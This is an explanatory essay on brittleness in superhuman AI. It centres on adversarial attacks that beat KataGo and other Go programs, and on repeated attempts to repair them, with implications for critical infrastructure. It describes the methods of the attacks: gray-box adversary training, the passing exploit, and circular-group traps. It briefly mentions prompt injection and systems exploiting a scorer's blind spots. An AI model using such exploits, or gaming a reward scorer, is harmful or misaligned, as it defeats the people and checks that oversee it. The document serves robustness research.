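# Brittleness in Superhuman AI Systems and Why It Matters for Critical Infrastructure and Large-Scale Use

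## The argument and the ideas it rests on

An AI system is brittle when it performs well on typical inputs but some small or uncommon changes to them cause severe failures. A system can be superhuman on average, meaning better than the best humans across ordinary cases, and still fail on an input that an amateur would handle. Some AI safety researchers argue that this combination becomes dangerous once such systems help run power grids, water supplies, transport or markets, or once very many people depend on the same system.

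FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, made the argument in July 2023. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) reported that Go programs stronger than any champion could lose to much weaker opponents who knew the right trick. They took this as a warning about AI in general, because a more powerful system in a more serious job might also have a hidden weakness. They named two such jobs, running critical infrastructure and making automated trades, where "bad actors" would have a reason to exploit such a weakness. They thought it unwise, for now, to use AI where security depends on it. Where only safety depends on it, they urged serious caution, because conditions in use always differ somewhat from conditions in training.

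FAR.AI repeated the concern in 2024 in *Beyond the Board*, this time naming critical infrastructure and "large-scale applications". The accompanying paper, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), also names safety-critical systems and use "at a societal scale". Parts of the reasoning are older than the Go results. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) observed that, for self-driving cars, the harm from one mistake can outweigh all the benefits of normal operation.

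### Terms

Average-case performance is how well a system does on typical inputs, and worst-case performance is how well it does on the inputs it handles worst. The two can be far apart in image recognition. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that small, deliberate changes to the images can often reduce a program's accuracy from superhuman to the level of random guessing.

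Let f(x) be the system's answer to an input x, let y be the right answer, and let L(f(x), y) measure how bad the mistake is. The average-case error is E[L(f(x), y)], the mean over inputs from ordinary use. Carlini and colleagues give a common measure of worst-case error, E[max L(f(x′), y)], where the maximum runs over every altered input x′ within a small distance ε of x. A few hundred or a few thousand samples are often enough to estimate the average-case error. The worst-case error is usually impossible to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it by attacking the system as hard as they can.

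Brittleness is a large gap between average-case and worst-case performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the everyday example of a language-model agent (a language model that can take actions through software tools) failing because a database returns its columns in a different order.

A blind spot is a class of situations that a system repeatedly misjudges, usually without any sign of doubt. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports very small blind spots in language models given school maths problems with the names and numbers changed. In a problem about coloured golf balls, 82% of one model's failures came when the blue share was 2/7. The study tested three small models, and in two other pairings of model and problem, a single value in each accounted for 81% and 86% of the failures.

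Critical infrastructure means systems, such as a city's water supply, whose loss would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy. The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. Much of this infrastructure depends on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes, for example by opening a valve or tripping a breaker. The glossary entry *operational technology* from NIST, the US standards institute, also lists building management and fire control systems.

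Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a system's training data and the conditions in which people use it. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC (2025), call this "model drift" and warn that a model trained on old sensor readings becomes less accurate when a plant changes its production process. A correlated failure occurs when many copies of a system, or many similar systems, fail at once for the same reason. If a thousand delivery robots run the same software and an unfamiliar road sign stops one of them, the same sign will stop any others that pass it.

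### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. High capability does not remove blind spots.
2. Blind spots can be found, and they are hard to repair.
3. Deployment exposes them to rare conditions, or to people with a reason to use them.
4. Scale, shared models and lost fallbacks make one failure costly.

A fallback is the simpler system, manual procedure or safe state that takes over when the AI component fails.

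One claim in the argument is that capability does not remove blind spots. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, treat it as an open question whether gains in average-case performance carry over to the worst case. It is reasonable to hope that they do, because developers could then make systems robust just by making them more capable. One reason for doubt is that training mostly improves performance on the situations that appear in it. A situation that almost never appears has almost no effect on the training score, however badly the system handles it.

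Rabanser and colleagues looked for such a carry-over in language-model agents. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, through two sets of tasks, repeating each task, rewording the instructions and injecting faults. Over those 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. Most models performed well with reordered data and broken tools, but many still did worse when the same instruction was worded differently. The study covered only ordinary variation, not deliberate attacks. Go programs and weather models give a cleaner test of the claim about capability, because we can say that they beat the best human or conventional method on average and then look at how they perform on unusual inputs.

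An adversary is a person or program that finds a system's blind spots by deliberately searching for inputs on which it fails. Deliberate search matters because random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. In the simulated driving and walking tasks of *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, reliably finding even one failing input by random testing could take more computation than training the system. A search that learned to predict where failures lay took far less.

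Repairing brittle systems is a separate difficulty. Carlini and colleagues describe how researchers kept proposing defences, most of which other researchers quickly broke. This is partly because a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. A defence that stops every known attack may still fall to an adaptive attack, which someone designs after learning how the defence works. Attempts to repair the Go programs test this part of the argument, as do efforts to protect language-model agents from prompt injection, in which an agent reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user.

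A weakness does harm only if something triggers it, so the argument also has to explain how that could happen. One way is by accident, as when a robotaxi fleet meets odd street conditions or a weather model meets a record extreme. Heavy use makes such encounters more likely. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release it to answer billions a day, so a rare failure may first appear after release.

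The other route is intent, where motive matters as much as opportunity. Carlini and colleagues expect adversaries wherever someone benefits from a system's misbehaviour, but they add that few people may have a financial reason to make a self-driving car crash. Trading algorithms give attackers a clearer motive, since anyone who can predict an algorithm's mistakes may be able to take money from its owner. Language-model agents with access to email or payments are similarly tempting targets. Power and water control systems fall somewhere between, because they offer a thief little obvious profit but have some appeal to a hostile state or an extortionist.

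On this argument, the setting around a failure determines whether it becomes a disaster. A shared model repeats the same mistake wherever it runs, and separately built systems can also share a weakness, as Gleave and colleagues found in Go programs from several developers. CISA and ASD's ACSC add in their guidance that AI can tie actions in a plant more tightly together, which raises the risk that one failure sets off the next. The point about lost fallbacks comes mostly from people who think about infrastructure rather than Go. CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need when it fails, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, expect humans to have fewer chances to step in as AI gradually replaces their labour. Robotaxi fleets that stall together and agents that serve very many people illustrate the effects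 of scale and shared software. The question of fallbacks is most pressing in power and water control, and the safeguards that engineers build around an unreliable AI component are largely attempts to keep fallbacks available.

The argument needs more premises to cover attacks than to cover accidents. For accidents, it requires only that a blind spot exists, that ordinary use eventually reaches it, and that the resulting failure does serious damage, even if nobody could have found the blind spot in advance. For attacks, someone must be able to find the blind spot, have a reason to exploit it, and be able to get the right input to the system before the operator fixes it.

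### One error in a million

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets one input in a million wrong, an accuracy of 99.9999%. By chance alone, it will make about one error every 100 days. The operator would see three or four errors in a typical year, and none in about one year in forty.

Now suppose that an adversary knows one of the failing inputs and can present it at will. If the failure is repeatable, a hundred attempts in one day produce a hundred errors, as many as would occur by chance in 27 years. The system has not changed, and 99.9999% is still its accuracy on ordinary inputs. But that figure is an average weighted by how often each input normally occurs, so it does not predict the error rate when an adversary chooses the inputs.

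Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of safety against an adversary. Two systems can be equally accurate even if anybody could discover and submit the inputs that make one fail, while no outsider could ever bring about the inputs that make the other fail. Safety against an adversary depends on how hard a failing input is to find, whether an outsider can present it, and how many times it will work before somebody notices, none of which average accuracy measures.

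The example does assume that the same input fails each time. Many language models answer with some randomness, and a purely random error would not repeat reliably. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that the assumption is fair for some rare errors. They asked each model every question many times and took the majority answer, which removed random slips. The errors that remained were even more concentrated on a few inputs.

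Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem beforehand. A test on 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of containing even one failure of the system in the example, and reaching a 95% chance would take about three million inputs. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. They also point out that if a strong adversary tries to break a system and fails, that is good evidence that unforeseen bad luck will not break it either.

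Accidental errors also add up when a system is very widely used. At a billion queries a day, one error in a million means a thousand errors every day. Kim and colleagues similarly compare two accuracy rates that both sound nearly perfect. Over a million queries, 99.9% accuracy gives 1,000 failures and 99.999% gives 10.

### Two neighbouring risks

Brittleness is a different risk from the use of AI to attack infrastructure, such as when a criminal uses a language model to write software that breaks into a utility's network. In that case the AI may work as its user wants, and the utility need not use any AI itself. A 2024 workshop report by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, also distinguishes failures of AI systems inside infrastructure from malicious use of AI from outside. The US Department of Homeland Security's guidelines use three categories,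 which Industrial Cyber lists as attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design. Brittleness belongs to the last two. Both risks can occur in a single incident, since an attacker may use one AI system to search for the blind spots of another.

Brittleness is also a different problem from an AI system pursuing goals of its own. A brittle system may have exactly the goal its designers intended and still fail to achieve it on certain inputs. Conversely, Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent can be consistent and robust while pursuing something its user does not want. Gleave and colleagues see one connection between the two problems, which arises when developers use one AI system to score the behaviour of another during training, as they often do. If the scorer has blind spots, the system in training can learn to exploit them for a high score instead of learning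 the task.

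## Go programs that beat champions and lose to weak opponents

Computers overtook the best human Go players in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. By 2022 the strongest publicly available program was KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019 and which many professionals use to practise and analyse games. Wang and colleagues chose to attack KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They reasoned that if even KataGo had a serious weakness, many other AI systems probably had one too.

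### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a board, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties. Either player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins, so capturing one very large group can reverse the result.

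KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability to each possible next move and estimates who will win. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, then explores possible continuations, adding one position at a time to a growing tree. At KataGo's turns in the tree, it follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

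Here V(c) is the average of the network's estimates for the positions explored after move c, and p(c) is the probability the network gave to that move. N is the number of positions explored from the current point, n(c) is the number explored after c, and α is a constant. The first term is larger for moves that have looked good so far, and the second is larger for moves that the network gave a high probability but the search has explored little.

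Each trip through the tree is one visit, so "4,096 visits" means 4,096 trips before every move. More visits make KataGo stronger. But both terms of the formula depend on the network's estimates, so if those are badly wrong for a type of position, the search may need many visits to correct them.

KataGo learned through self-play, playing about 57 million games against itself. Training adjusted its network to predict the winner of each game and the moves that the search chose. As the network improved, so did the search, which produced better games to learn from. In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Practical self-play does not guarantee this, but it was reasonable to hope that so many games against an equally strong opponent would expose most serious weaknesses.

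### Training the adversary

Wang and colleagues trained a second Go program, the adversary, to beat a copy of KataGo whose network no longer changed. The adversary started with a random network and learned only from its own moves. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers moved it on to a stronger version or let KataGo search more.

During a game the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its advantage was what the researchers call gray-box access. It could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but not the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine that output. When the adversary searched for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has the same access.

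A program that beats KataGo might simply be better at Go. To rule this out, the researchers looked for an adversary that beat KataGo but lost to players whom KataGo would easily beat. They also tracked how much computing the adversary needed, since beating KataGo by training a stronger Go program for longer would hardly count as an attack.

Game theorists measure a fixed strategy's worst-case performance by its exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent would gain against it than if both sides played perfectly. Nobody can calculate this for Go, which has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, but a successful adversary gives a lower bound.

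### Passing too early

Training the first adversary took about 20 days on a single graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, at about the level of a weak professional. The adversary secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, scattered a few hopeless stones there and passed. KataGo then passed too, which ended the game, and the adversary won on points.

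The adversary won because of how the computer rules score a game. Human players would agree the adversary's scattered stones were dead and award the game to KataGo. Under the experiment's rules, an empty area counted for a player only if it bordered no enemy stones, so a few stray stones cancelled most of KataGo's territory.

Several Go players objected that this was a technicality, in a discussion on the forum LessWrong under *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*. One of the researchers replied that KataGo had trained under the same rules, and at least one critic withdrew the objection. KataGo's own estimates support the researchers, because they show that it misjudged positions where passing was a mistake under those rules. In a sample of 250 games, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its final move, but it won only 1.2% of them.

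The critics were right that the weakness was narrow. It largely disappeared with a little search, and at 32 visits per move the adversary could no longer exploit it. Wang and colleagues also wrote a simple patch that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers then trained an adversary against the patched version. In the discussion under the post by Gleave and colleagues, Gleave recalled that the team had doubted the method would work and considered cancelling the run. They let it continue because they had idle processors, and a few days later the adversary's win rate jumped.

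### The circular group

The new adversary exploited a different weakness. It formed a small group of stones inside an area that KataGo dominated, and KataGo surrounded the group with stones that eventually joined into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounded the ring from the outside and captured it.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. A strong Go player on the team analysed one game in which KataGo could have saved its ring at any time before move 189. Someone who had played for only a few months might have found the moves it needed.

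The adversary used 600 visits per move in all the matches below. The win rates come from the final version of the paper. Wang and colleagues had trained a weaker adversary for an earlier version, and it won 77% of games when its opponent searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

| KataGo's search per move | KataGo version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
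| None | Unpatched | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | Unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | Unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | Unpatched | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at around 128 visits, so at 4,096 it is far stronger than any human. At 10 million visits, a single move can take over an hour on a high-end home computer. The last two rows are less certain, because with only 50 games the true win rate behind the 72% could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%. The researchers also had to split the largest searches across many parallel threads, which tends to weaken KataGo somewhat. Even so, the adversary had trained against at most about 131,000 visits, and it won most games against a version that searched 76 times as much.

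More search helped KataGo. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits, and with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary had partly adapted to deeper search by setting traps further ahead. When the researchers took five positions from games KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and gave it a billion visits for each, it still chose a losing move in all five.

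Training this second adversary took much more compute than training the first. It used 14% of KataGo's training compute, equivalent to about six years on one graphics processor. Much of that compute was used to run KataGo's deep searches, and the adversary played only about a million games, under 2% of KataGo's total. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's training compute, already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

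Wu offered a theory of why KataGo misjudges rings in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. The network may count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works when the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can travel all the way round, so the network counts the same liberties again and judges the group to be much safer than it is.

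A correct method would be harder to learn, and self-play rarely required it. Wu estimated that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than one in a thousand normal games. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right.

Experiments with edited positions support him. Wang and colleagues changed one or two stones to break the ring in each position, leaving the best move and the safety of every group the same. Many versions of KataGo judged the original and edited positions very differently. The researchers also found a few channels deep in the network whose activity changed sharply when they broke the ring. These results are good evidence that the ring itself causes the error, although they do not prove that the network is double-counting liberties.

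### Weak players, human imitators and other programs

The adversary that beats KataGo is bad at Go. The researchers put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, the level of a novice. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice himself, beat it convincingly, according to FAR AI's *Human games*. The adversary modeled its human opponents inaccurately, because it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. But the researchers doubt a better model would have helped much, because even other versions of KataGo could be hard for it to beat.

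People can also use the strategy without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, another co-author, learned it by studying the adversary's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on the server, which ran a custom version of KataGo that the team had not built. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Unlike the adversary program, which plays at a novice level, Pelrine is a very good amateur. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares his level to that of an international master in chess and warns that most readers could not repeat his wins.

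Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1%) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5%), with both programs at settings that Wang and colleagues expected to be superhuman. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs, and this adversary loses to novices. It was also handicapped because it predicted both opponents' moves as if they were KataGo. Pelrine beat Leela Zero by hand, and other people have used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese program Fine Art. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, on positions with rings, which all three badly misjudged.

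### Whether KataGo is superhuman

The post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objects to calling these programs superhuman when strong amateurs can beat KataGo repeatedly. Its author argued in the comments that players win by knowing things their opponents do not, and that a win counts the same wherever that knowledge came from. Someone who used a computer to prepare for a match against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, and won, would still have beaten Carlsen.

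A commenter replied that the comparison changes if you can query a simulation of Carlsen millions of times to find a weakness, and that it is then doubtful whether you are the one beating him. The author answered that Carlsen probably has no weakness that a generally weak player could exploit the way the adversary exploits KataGo.

The people in this exchange disagree about whether "superhuman" describes a program's usual play or its play against every possible opponent, but none of them disputes the results. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Gleave told the magazine that his team had started saying "typically superhuman".

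### From Go to other systems

Go is in some ways a favourable setting for robustness. KataGo is far above human level, trained against an opponent that was always trying to beat it, and searches ahead before it moves. Most AI systems have fewer of these advantages. It is therefore surprising that such a simple weakness survived, and that nobody is known to have exploited it during three years of use by keen players and professionals.

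Go programs had blind spots before this one. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, a pattern that beginners learn. KataGo avoids that problem because hand-written code gives its network extra information about ladders. Developers can add such code only for weaknesses they already know about.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The programs that lost to the circular strategy have similar designs and training methods, so their shared weakness is less informative about systems built differently. A DeepMind team separately found a way to beat a copy of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which Gleave and colleagues took as strong evidence of a flaw in the whole approach. But a commenter on their post noted that DeepMind's exploit sounded much like the passing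 weakness, which was easy to patch.

Some specialists thought the result was already known. A critic quoted in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that textbooks on multi-agent systems already explain that simple self-play can produce exploitable strategies. The researchers replied that most of the machine learning experts they had consulted expected the attack to fail. Gleave later recalled that about half of the people who commented on the project called success extremely unlikely and the other half called it obvious. He had not surveyed them formally, but if he is right, the experiment settled a real disagreement. It showed that a highly skilled system can have a severe blind spot, but not how common such blind spots are in other kinds of AI.

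A more practical objection is that real attackers rarely get this much practice. The adversary played about a million games against a copy of KataGo that never changed. A power company would not let an outsider run a million experiments on its control system, and it might change or disconnect the system after the first few failures.

The results with other programs and human players answer much of this objection. The adversary had never trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo. Pelrine did not need to see any network's output during his games, and he beat a bot on a public server under ordinary conditions. Once a program had found the strategy, which took a lot of computation, people could learn it and teach it to others. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could develop an attack on an open-source system and then use it on a closed one. Searches for such weaknesses may also come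 to need less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for failures in multi-agent systems without training an adversary.

The objection still has some force when the target is one of a kind and the attacker has no access to a similar system. An automated attack did not always carry over even between versions of KataGo. As the passing adversary improved against the newest version, its win rate against an older one fell to about 22%. A system built on a widely available model is more exposed, because an attacker can practise on a copy.

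Assuming that the target stays fixed for a while is also realistic, since many deployed models do not learn from their mistakes between updates. The bot that Pelrine played kept losing to the same strategy, whereas a human opponent would probably have grown suspicious. KataGo's developers responded by adding circular positions to its training in December 2022. The original adversary then almost stopped winning, but after further training it could beat the updated program too.

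## Attempts to repair the Go programs

Tseng and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind the original attack, tested three ways to fix the blind spot in KataGo.

The researchers had reasons to expect that they could repair the programs. An opponent can attack KataGo only by making legal moves. In some tasks a system has to give up ordinary accuracy to resist attacks, but nothing in the rules of Go requires this. The researchers also knew which attack they wanted to prevent. A person can explain the circular trick and the defence against it to a novice in a few minutes. The defence is to capture the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring.

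### Three standards of robustness

Any Go program can lose to a stronger one, so robustness cannot mean never losing. Tseng and colleagues proposed three standards instead.

A program is human-robust if nobody can make it commit losing blunders that a human would avoid. The test involves a hypothetical observer who knows where the program is about to go wrong and hands those moves to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person would consistently and deliberately do much better, without the benefit of hindsight. The word "deliberately" rules out lucky habits, such as some beginners' rush to capture stones that are already dead. This habit happens to block certain attacks, but beginners drop it as they improve.

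Training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats the program at a given rate, when the adversary uses no more compute per move than the program does. Researchers can conveniently express it as a share of the program's own training compute. For a win rate of 50%, the share can never exceed 100%, because repeating the program's training produces an equal opponent. Researchers can only put an upper limit on this robustness, because an attack that needs less compute may always exist.

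Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the program's results against an adversary improve when it searches more before each move. The natural baseline is how quickly its results improve against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. If the program needs a larger increase in search to beat the adversary than to beat the copy, the extra search is not correcting its mistakes very well.

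### Training on hand-made positions

Adversarial training means training a system on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them. In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from circular positions. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more positions to add. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without using search, according to the research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

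Further training against the May 2023 network brought the adversary's win rate back up to 47% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then attacked the strongest network from December 2023, which had received about three times as much adversarial training. Their new circular adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, which suggests that Wu's training had reduced the number of circular attacks that worked.

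Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. It steered KataGo into positions where KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason. After the adversary captured them, KataGo needed to capture a stone back, but the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, made that move illegal. A group of the adversary's stones that had been dead then came back to life. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the about 64 this network needs to be superhuman. Training the adversary took 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

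Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised. Similar shapes are fairly common in real games, where they are usually harmless, and the exact form of the superko rule almost never matters. He also found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions, so the weakness was probably not new.

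In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. The circular adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3% against the May 2024 network, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another circular adversary, which made a larger, oblong ring and beat the same network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

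That last attack needed little compute because it started from an existing adversary. The additional training took 293 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), about 0.7% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network. The adversary was still improving when the researchers stopped training it.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's repairs relied on people to find dangerous positions, and months could pass between attacks. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process. They started with the original circular adversary and a 2022 KataGo network that had no adversarial training. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a fixed copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved defender. They repeated this nine times.

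In every round, the defender was soon winning more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, and it continued to beat the earlier ones. But it rarely won every game, even though these adversaries play ordinary Go very badly.

After the defender's ninth round of training, the adversary trained against it one last time and then won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The adversary's training, including what it inherited from earlier rounds, used 26% as much compute as the defender's.

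The final adversary could beat the defenders from rounds five, six and eight, even when those defenders searched deeply. The adversaries from those rounds had done poorly once the defender searched more than a little, which might have been a sign that the defender had become robust. The researchers instead think those adversaries had got stuck on poor strategies. Carlini and colleagues argued that a strong adversary's failure is good evidence of safety, but these failures were mostly evidence that the adversaries were weak.

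Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, while training the defender against them took only 282. Finding each new weakness took far more computing than repairing it, so the researchers ran out of computing while many attacks were still left to find.

They also tested the final defender against two adversaries not used in the nine rounds. One was trained from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to form rings. It independently learned a circular attack in which it left many of its stones in "atari", where KataGo could capture them on its next move. This atari adversary, trained with about 5% of the defender's training compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other adversary tended to pass on its first few moves, and its win rate fell from 91% to 5% with the same increase in visits.

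### A different kind of network

To test Wu's theory that the convolutional design causes the error, Tseng and colleagues replaced the main part of the network with a vision transformer, in which every layer can compare distant parts of the board directly. They trained this network from scratch through self-play. It won two of three games against professionals. They estimated that its rating at 65,536 visits was slightly above the highest any human had reached.

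The new transformer network still had the weakness. The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, similar to its record against ELF OpenGo. After further training, an adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand, and his attack was the easiest of the new ones to carry out.

The transformer misjudged a ring even on a small 11×11 board. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate dropped to 1.7%.

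This experiment is weaker evidence than the others of how much training an attack needs. The transformer had far less training than KataGo, and its adversary had more than four times as much training as the transformer, most of it carried over from the original attack. The transformer also had only 16 layers, and the researchers do not rule out that a much deeper one would withstand the attack. The failure on a small board makes that less likely, because a network needs fewer layers to process the whole of a small board.

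Combining convolutional and transformer layers may help. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a hybrid with some transformer layers on the same million human games. Each then played 720 games against the original circular adversary, from openings that already contained a circular pattern. The adversary won 70.44% of games against the convolutional network but only 23.91% against the hybrid, so a network's design seems to affect how well it handles these patterns. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the hybrid, and KataGo's defended networks also did well against the original adversary before they lost to adapted ones.

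### How far the defences worked

The table gives the adversaries' win rates in the experiments by Tseng and colleagues. The compute column compares each adversary's total training, including any it inherited, with that of the network it attacked. A dash means the paper's summary of results gives no figure.

| Network under attack | Adversary | Compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
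|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Circular | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Circular, larger ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Final adversary | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| After nine rounds | Passing at the start | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
| Vision transformer | Original | 393% | 2.5% | – | – |
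| Vision transformer | Retrained | 467% | – | – | 78% |

None of the networks is human-robust. An amateur who took over at the right moment could defeat these attacks almost every time, either by capturing the group inside the ring or by not offering the gift.

The defences somewhat increased the training compute an attack needed. At 4,096 visits, none of the adversaries in the table, including one that used 26% of the defender's training compute, did as well as the original adversary had against the undefended KataGo. But an attack that needs a tenth or a quarter of the training compute of the system it defeats still takes relatively little.

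Extra search gave the most encouraging results. It almost completely stopped the atari adversary and the one that passes at the start, and it helped greatly against the gift attack. These adversaries' wins against opponents using 512 visits were not entirely due to their own larger search of 600 visits, since they still won between 13% and 29% of games when they did no search at all. The strongest circular adversaries were harder to stop, and the defended networks needed more extra search to beat them than to beat copies of themselves.

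It is also unclear whether the atari adversary had reached its limit. Its progress had stalled when the researchers stopped, but the original adversary had also stalled before it suddenly improved. The final adversary won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, so deeper search had not removed the circular weakness from that defender.

The defences also made attacks harder for humans, though not consistently. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy the first new circular attack on the December 2023 network at 512 visits, and he could not make the gift attack work at 256 visits or more. But he beat the same network with the larger ring on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

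Becoming more robust made the defender from the nine rounds slightly weaker in ordinary play. It lost 66% of its games to the undefended network it had started from, though it was still clearly superhuman.

### Why the weakness persists

The transformer experiment makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the root cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause. A program that trains against itself always meets an equally strong opponent that evaluates the board the same way. If neither side tries to build rings, both can learn a way of judging groups that works in their own games but fails in others.

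They reached this explanation by elimination and did not test it directly. A direct test would be to train an equally strong Go program by a different method, such as one that keeps a varied population of opponents. The results of Ju and colleagues cast some doubt on the explanation, because their networks learned from human games and the convolutional one still handled rings badly. Large rings are presumably rare in human games too, so the lack of examples may matter more than self-play.

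Another explanation is that the networks never learn the general concept of a ring. After nine rounds, the defender had played a great many games against circular attacks, yet it lost to a ring with a different group inside. A person who can beat one of these variations can beat nearly all of them.

Wu argued in an online discussion of the results that the variants are one family, and that it matters little which one a particular adversary finds. Rings differ in size, in whether they enclose a safe space for their own stones, in how many liberties each group has, and in whether the group inside is alive. These differences combine to produce an enormous number of situations. Ordinary fights between groups are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them, and what the network learns there does not carry over well enough to rings. Many separate flaws therefore remain, and an adversary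 finds one or two of them and then has little reason to look for more.

This account explains why each repair stopped the known attack and why the next attack was so often another ring. It also fits the finding that the final adversary from the nine rounds won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. The experiments support the claim that the defences generalise poorly, but they don't show why a network that has learned so much else about Go fails to learn this, or whether far more varied examples would be enough. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might work, but nobody has yet found an efficient way to produce one.

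A third explanation comes from research outside Go. Neural networks seem to represent more features, such as "this is a wheel" or "this text is in French", than they have neurons. They manage this by letting features share neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose that a network represents feature i as a direction vᵢ in the space of its neurons' activity, and that the feature is present with strength aᵢ. When a later part of the network reads off feature j, it gets

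aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other feature i

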